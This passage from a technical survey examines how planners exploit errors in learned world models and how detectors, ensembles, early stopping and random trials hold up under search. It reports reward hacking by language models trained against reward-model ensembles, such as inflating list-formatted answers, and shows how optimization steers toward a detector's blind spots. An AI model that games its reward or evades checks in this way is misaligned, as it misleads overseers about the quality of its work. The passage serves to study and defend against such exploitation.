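On average, about 8 real plans and 7 artifacts pass out of 9,000 candidates, so picking one of those 15 at random would work about half the time. But the planner picks the one with the highest predicted return, and a model error can push an artifact's predicted return above what the environment allows any real plan to achieve. In the two rooms, the plan through solid wall has a predicted return of −5 and the plan through the door −12, so unless there is a real shortcut, the planner picks an artifact whenever one passes.

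CEM's candidates are not independent. If all the artifacts cross the same stretch of wall and the detector treats them alike, the chance of a miss stays near 20% however many there are. But CEM samples each new round near the survivors of the last one, so an artifact that passes early will soon have many near-copies. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) bounds a world model's error for the first candidates a planner draws, but notes that the bound no longer applies directly once the planner refits its distribution.

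Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a similar result for language models that judge *K* candidate answers. The winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, where *v* limits the spread of the judges' errors. This bound is only about a quarter larger with 9,000 candidates than with 300. It still holds if the candidates depend on earlier scores, as long as the next candidate's error still averages zero and keeps the same spread given everything the search has seen. CEM can easily break this condition, because once plans through the wall have scored well, the next candidates will cross the wall too, and their scores will be too high on average.

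### When a larger search helps

More search isn't always harmful. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) took planning problems with a known solution and scored that solution with the planner's own cost function. If it had a lower cost than every candidate CEM had tried, the search had missed a plan that scored better under the model. Otherwise, the model's scores for the candidates were wrong.

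With DINO-WM on PushT, the search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot manipulation tasks, the model was at fault in all 67. The cost worked well there when Jia and colleagues computed it from the images the simulator reached, with an AUROC of 0.94 for separating successes from failures. Computed from predicted images, it had an AUROC of 0.54. A search with four times as many candidates solved 70 of 96 PushT problems instead of 62, but 43 of 112 Metaworld problems instead of 45, although it lowered the predicted cost on 108 of them. (With JEPA-WM, the larger search solved 34 Metaworld problems instead of 27, which could be chance.)

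Jia and colleagues also attribute 19 of 25 failures on Wall to the search, while Tian and colleagues found that CEM abandoned successful plans for artifacts there. Both can be right, because an artifact can have a higher predicted cost than a scripted path that ends at the goal, but a lower predicted cost than an earlier CEM plan that only came close enough to count as a success.

A stronger optimizer doesn't necessarily exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that use gradients with planners that only sample. All of them overestimated their returns by about 2 (2.05 to 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon). The paper attributes this to a value function trained to be optimistic, which raised the estimates for every planner.

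### A detector in the loop

To use a detector during the search, the planner subtracts a weighted suspicion score *u* from the predicted return *R̂* of each action sequence *a*:

$$J(a)=\hat R(a)-\lambda\,u(a)$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for the reward at a single step, with the model's uncertainty as *u*. A plan now scores well if its predicted return is high and its suspicion score is low. Sound plans can meet both conditions, but so can plans that the model and the detector both misjudge.

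Suppose the door plan has a suspicion score of 0 and plans through solid wall have a suspicion score of 3, except along one fiftieth of the wall, where it is only 0.5. With λ = 4, most wall plans score −5 − 12 = −17, which is lower than the door plan's −12. But a plan through the weak spot scores −5 − 2 = −7, which is higher than the door plan's score.

A planner that searched on predicted return alone would not favor the weak spot, so the detector would catch about 98% of its wall plans afterwards. Including the detector in the search makes the planner favor plans that use the weak spot. If 30 of the first 300 sequences cross the wall at random places, there is a 45% chance that at least one uses the weak spot. That sequence would be the best of the round, and the next round would probably contain more like it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same problem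 for world models, where optimization concentrates on errors that are rare in the training data. A detector's accuracy on ordinary plans is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy when a planner searches against it.

A detector can still help when its score is part of the planner's objective. The round-trip check, which compares planned actions with those inferred from the predicted states, is used this way and nearly doubled CEM's success rate on Wall. A penalty helps as long as the search finds sound, high-reward plans more easily than artifacts that escape the detector.

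### Detectors on plans that a long search had spoiled

The table breaks down the AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.63 that Tian and colleagues found for plans selected by CEM. They used problems that CEM had solved at some iteration, so each later plan either still worked or had become an artifact.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to its nearest neighbour in the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
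| Best of several other OOD scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The third row slightly overstates performance because it shows whichever score did best for each world model. Even so, nothing in the table is close to a usable detector.

The planner hadn't used any of the OOD scores in its search, so it had not learned to avoid them. The signal disappeared because the search optimized something closely related. CEM lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200, which left both the artifacts and the sound plans with very low costs. It also brought the last predicted state *ẑ* close to the goal's latent state *g*. If *D* is the distance to the nearest state in the training data, then

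$$|D(\hat z)-D(g)|\;\le\;\lVert\hat z-g\rVert$$

The right side is the distance that CEM minimizes. As it shrinks, *D*(*ẑ*) approaches *D*(*g*), which depends only on the goal. An artifact and a sound plan for the same problem then get almost the same novelty score. Consistent with this, the predicted end of an artifact was as close to the training data as a real image in all but one case on Wall and in 95% of cases on Cube.

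The inequality covers only the last state. An earlier state or transition could still look odd, although predictions may drift back to familiar states soon after an error. The inequality doesn't apply to the two action scores, and they do somewhat better on Wall, where the artifacts rely on overly large actions. The table omits ensemble disagreement and scores for single transitions, so it doesn't show that every detector fails on searched plans. But it shows that keeping a score out of the search is not enough if the search optimizes something similar.

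### Doubling the search with the round-trip check

The planner uses the round-trip check during search, so a longer search has more chances to find a bad plan that passes it. Tian and colleagues ran CEM with and without the check at three search budgets. The table gives the success rate of the final plan without replanning.

| Candidates × iterations | Wall, CEM alone | Wall, with check | Cube, CEM alone | Cube, with check | TwoRoom, CEM alone | TwoRoom, with check |
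|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 30 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 900 × 30 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 300 × 60 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

When the number of iterations doubled, the success rate with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall, a drop of about 16 out of 148 problems, and rose slightly on Cube. The drop on Wall is probably real, since it is about twice its standard error if the two runs are treated as independent.

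The number of candidates can't explain the harm on Wall. The middle budget did no harm there, even though the planner evaluated 27,000 sequences with it and only 18,000 with the last budget. Refitting the distribution 60 times seems to matter more than drawing more samples each time, which is another reason to distrust calculations that treat candidates as independent.

The drop may mean that the planner found plans that get past the check, but CEM alone also lost 11 percentage points on Wall. Some of the new failures could be plans that had large residuals but were chosen anyway because their predicted cost was so low. That would mean the check worked but the penalty was too weak. Failures with small residuals would instead mean that the search had found plans on which the model and the check are both wrong. The paper doesn't report the residuals of these failures, so the cause is unclear.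 The Cube results show that a longer search doesn't always make a check less effective, at least up to 60 iterations.

### Ensembles under optimization

Ensembles were an early defence against exploitation. Lutter and colleagues had the planner average the predicted reward over the members of an ensemble. For deterministic models, this doubled the reward in the ball-and-cup task and raised it by up to 20% in other tasks, with little gain beyond five members. The planner still exploited the models, and the humanoid that floated in mid-air came from planning with ensembles. Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation.

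Agents that learn only from recorded data often also use an uncertainty penalty, as MOPO does. How well the penalty works depends on how accurate the uncertainty estimate is. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that ensemble variance mixes epistemic uncertainty with randomness in the environment. According to *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), predicted returns and uncertainty estimates can both be wrong far from the data, and the penalty's weight needs careful tuning. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate estimates often make the trained agent worse.

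*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) reports a case where penalising ensemble disagreement may have done harm. A simulated robot had to cross an arena with fixed and moving obstacles. It collided in 26% of 200 episodes without a penalty and in 34% with the heaviest disagreement penalty. Wang attributes this to the penalty favouring predictable places, which may be close to obstacles. A penalty from a network trained on past collisions reduced the rate to 14%.

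The increase from 26% to 34% could be chance, since it is less than two standard errors, assuming the episodes are independent. The planner also compared only 50 candidates at a time, and the outcome measured was collisions rather than model errors. The result is therefore better evidence that disagreement can be a poor signal than that the planner exploited it.

Wang recommends testing a score on held-out outcomes before using it as a penalty, and rejecting it if its AUROC is below 0.65. Every score in the table of spoiled plans would fail this test. But the inverse model, with an AUROC of 0.49, would also fail, even though the round-trip check uses a similar model successfully. The rule is therefore probably too strict for a penalty that only ranks candidates for one problem.

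*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied ensembles under heavier optimization in language models. Each ensemble combined five reward models, which score text by how likely people are to prefer it. In one kind of ensemble, the models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for the final training. In the other, the pretraining seeds differed too. A language model wrote several summaries of each post, and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. An evaluator preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the first kind of ensemble and 90% with the second.

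Neither kind of ensemble stopped the exploitation when Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against it. In one task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. The members all overrated lists, so disagreement among them could not reveal the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that using several evaluators gave a smoother reward than using one but led to the same late collapse, in which the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

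Afrin and Shihab put this into numbers. If *J* judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then

$$\text{variance of the average error}=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

The second formula assumes that no judge is consistently harsher or more lenient than the others on a given question. With five judges and σ² = 1, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance of the average error from 0.60 to 0.92 but reduces the expected disagreement from 0.40 to 0.08, so the ensemble becomes less reliable while its judges agree more. The paper also proves that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because a higher true quality with a lower shared error would produce the same scores. The two buildings with identical training data present the same difficulty.

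Averaging still helps somewhat. Choosing among 32 answers to mathematics problems by the average score of five judges, instead of a single judge's score, reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer's quality by about 0.11 on the judges' common scale. But the chosen answer was correct only 2.8 percentage points more often. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the benefit might differ with a better model.

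Research on adversarial examples points the same way, since attacks designed against a particular detector can often bypass it.

### Limiting the search

Stopping the search early is the easiest defence. Tian and colleagues chose a stopping iteration on separate problems. With it, CEM matched its best single iteration on Wall and improved from 0.64 to 0.68 on Cube, but gained nothing on TwoRoom. A shorter search also finds fewer good plans, which would matter on a task like PushT, where most failures happen because the search misses a solution.

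The planner can also stay close to familiar behaviour. *Back on Track* (2026) samples CEM's candidates around the action an existing policy would take, which reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this approach by proving an upper bound on the reward a planner can lose. The bound loosens as the planner departs from the behaviour in the training data.

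Jia and colleagues started the CEM search from recorded demonstrations with similar starts and goals. With DINO-WM, this raised the number of solved problems from 62 to 80 of 96 on PushT and from 45 to 88 of 112 on Metaworld. On another 168 Metaworld problems, they executed the average of the 30 nearest demonstrations without using the model. This solved 127 problems, compared with 84 when they used the model to pick one of the 30. On Wall, however, averaging solved only 3 of 64 problems, because the demonstrations pass through the door at different times.

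These methods need suitable demonstrations or a reasonable starting policy. They also make the planner less likely to try the gap behind the cupboard.

### Combining unlike detectors

A plan that has to pass several detectors can exploit only the errors they share. If each detector misses 20% of artifacts and passes 90% of sound plans, and their mistakes are independent, the earlier calculation gives:

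| Detectors | Artifacts missed | Chance of a miss, 300 candidates | Chance of a miss, 9,000 candidates | Sound plans kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 21% | over 99% | 90% |
| Two | 4% | 5% | 76% | 81% |
| Three | 0.8% | 1% | 25% | 73% |

Even three independent detectors are not enough for a search with 9,000 independent candidates, and they reject more than a quarter of the sound plans. Real detectors usually share some errors, and a very different detector, such as a physics engine, takes much more work to build and run than another ensemble.

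### Holding a detector back for the final choice

A designer can keep one detector out of the search and use it only to choose among the finalists, so that the planner can't steer towards that detector's errors. But the choice can only be as good as the best finalist. Jia and colleagues executed 900 of CEM's candidates for each of 64 PushT problems. CEM's top-ranked candidate solved 44 of the problems, and using a perfect detector to choose among all 900 would have raised that to only 47.

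A held-back detector is more useful when the list contains good plans that the model doesn't rank first. In 95% of the 168 Metaworld problems, at least one of the 30 demonstrations worked. Choosing the demonstration with the lowest cost on the model's predicted outcomes found a working one in 50% of the problems, barely better than the 45% for a random choice. Using the same cost on real outcomes found one in 80%. To get such a list from a search, the planner has to save varied candidates from earlier iterations, because by the last iteration they may all be versions of the same artifact.

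The list also needs to be short. If all ten finalists are artifacts and the detector independently misses each with probability 0.2, at least one will pass 89% of the time.

The detector is no longer a held-out test once the designer uses it to choose between planners. Suppose 30% of planner A's plans are artifacts and the detector catches 80% of them, so it flags 24% of A's plans (ignoring false alarms). Suppose also that 40% of planner B's plans are artifacts, but of a kind the detector catches only half the time, so it flags 20%. The designer would choose B, even though it produces more artifacts. Many rounds of such choices amount to searching against the detector by hand. It is safer to compare planners by executed return and use the detector only to check individual plans.

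Even a detector that nobody has reused may share the search's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained language models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a general language model that was not trained on those data. They found more exploitation when they used the general model. A held-back detector should therefore be trained on different data where possible.

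### Random trials and retraining

The planner can't exploit a real trial in the same way, because the environment determines the result. To estimate how many artifacts get past the detectors, an agent should execute a random sample of the plans that pass. If it ran only the plans that looked doubtful, it would learn about false alarms but little about misses. If 30% of the plans that pass are artifacts, an estimate from 100 random trials has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the agent tries one in every 20 plans that pass, it needs 2,000 of them to reach 100 trials. The method is unsuitable where a single failure would be too harmful.

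The agent can then retrain its world model on the artifacts it has found. Lutter and colleagues suggested including the planner in training so that the model learns from the errors the planner exploits. Retraining removes known errors, but the planner will still search the corrected model for others.

Retraining only on artifacts that the detector caught can raise its miss rate. Suppose the detector catches 80 of 100 artifacts, and retraining removes 90% of the kinds the detector caught and none of the kinds it missed. The detector then catches 8 of the remaining 28 artifacts and misses 20, so its miss rate rises from 20% to 71% even though there are fewer artifacts. The training data should therefore include missed artifacts found through random trials, and the designer has to remeasure the detector's miss rate after each round.
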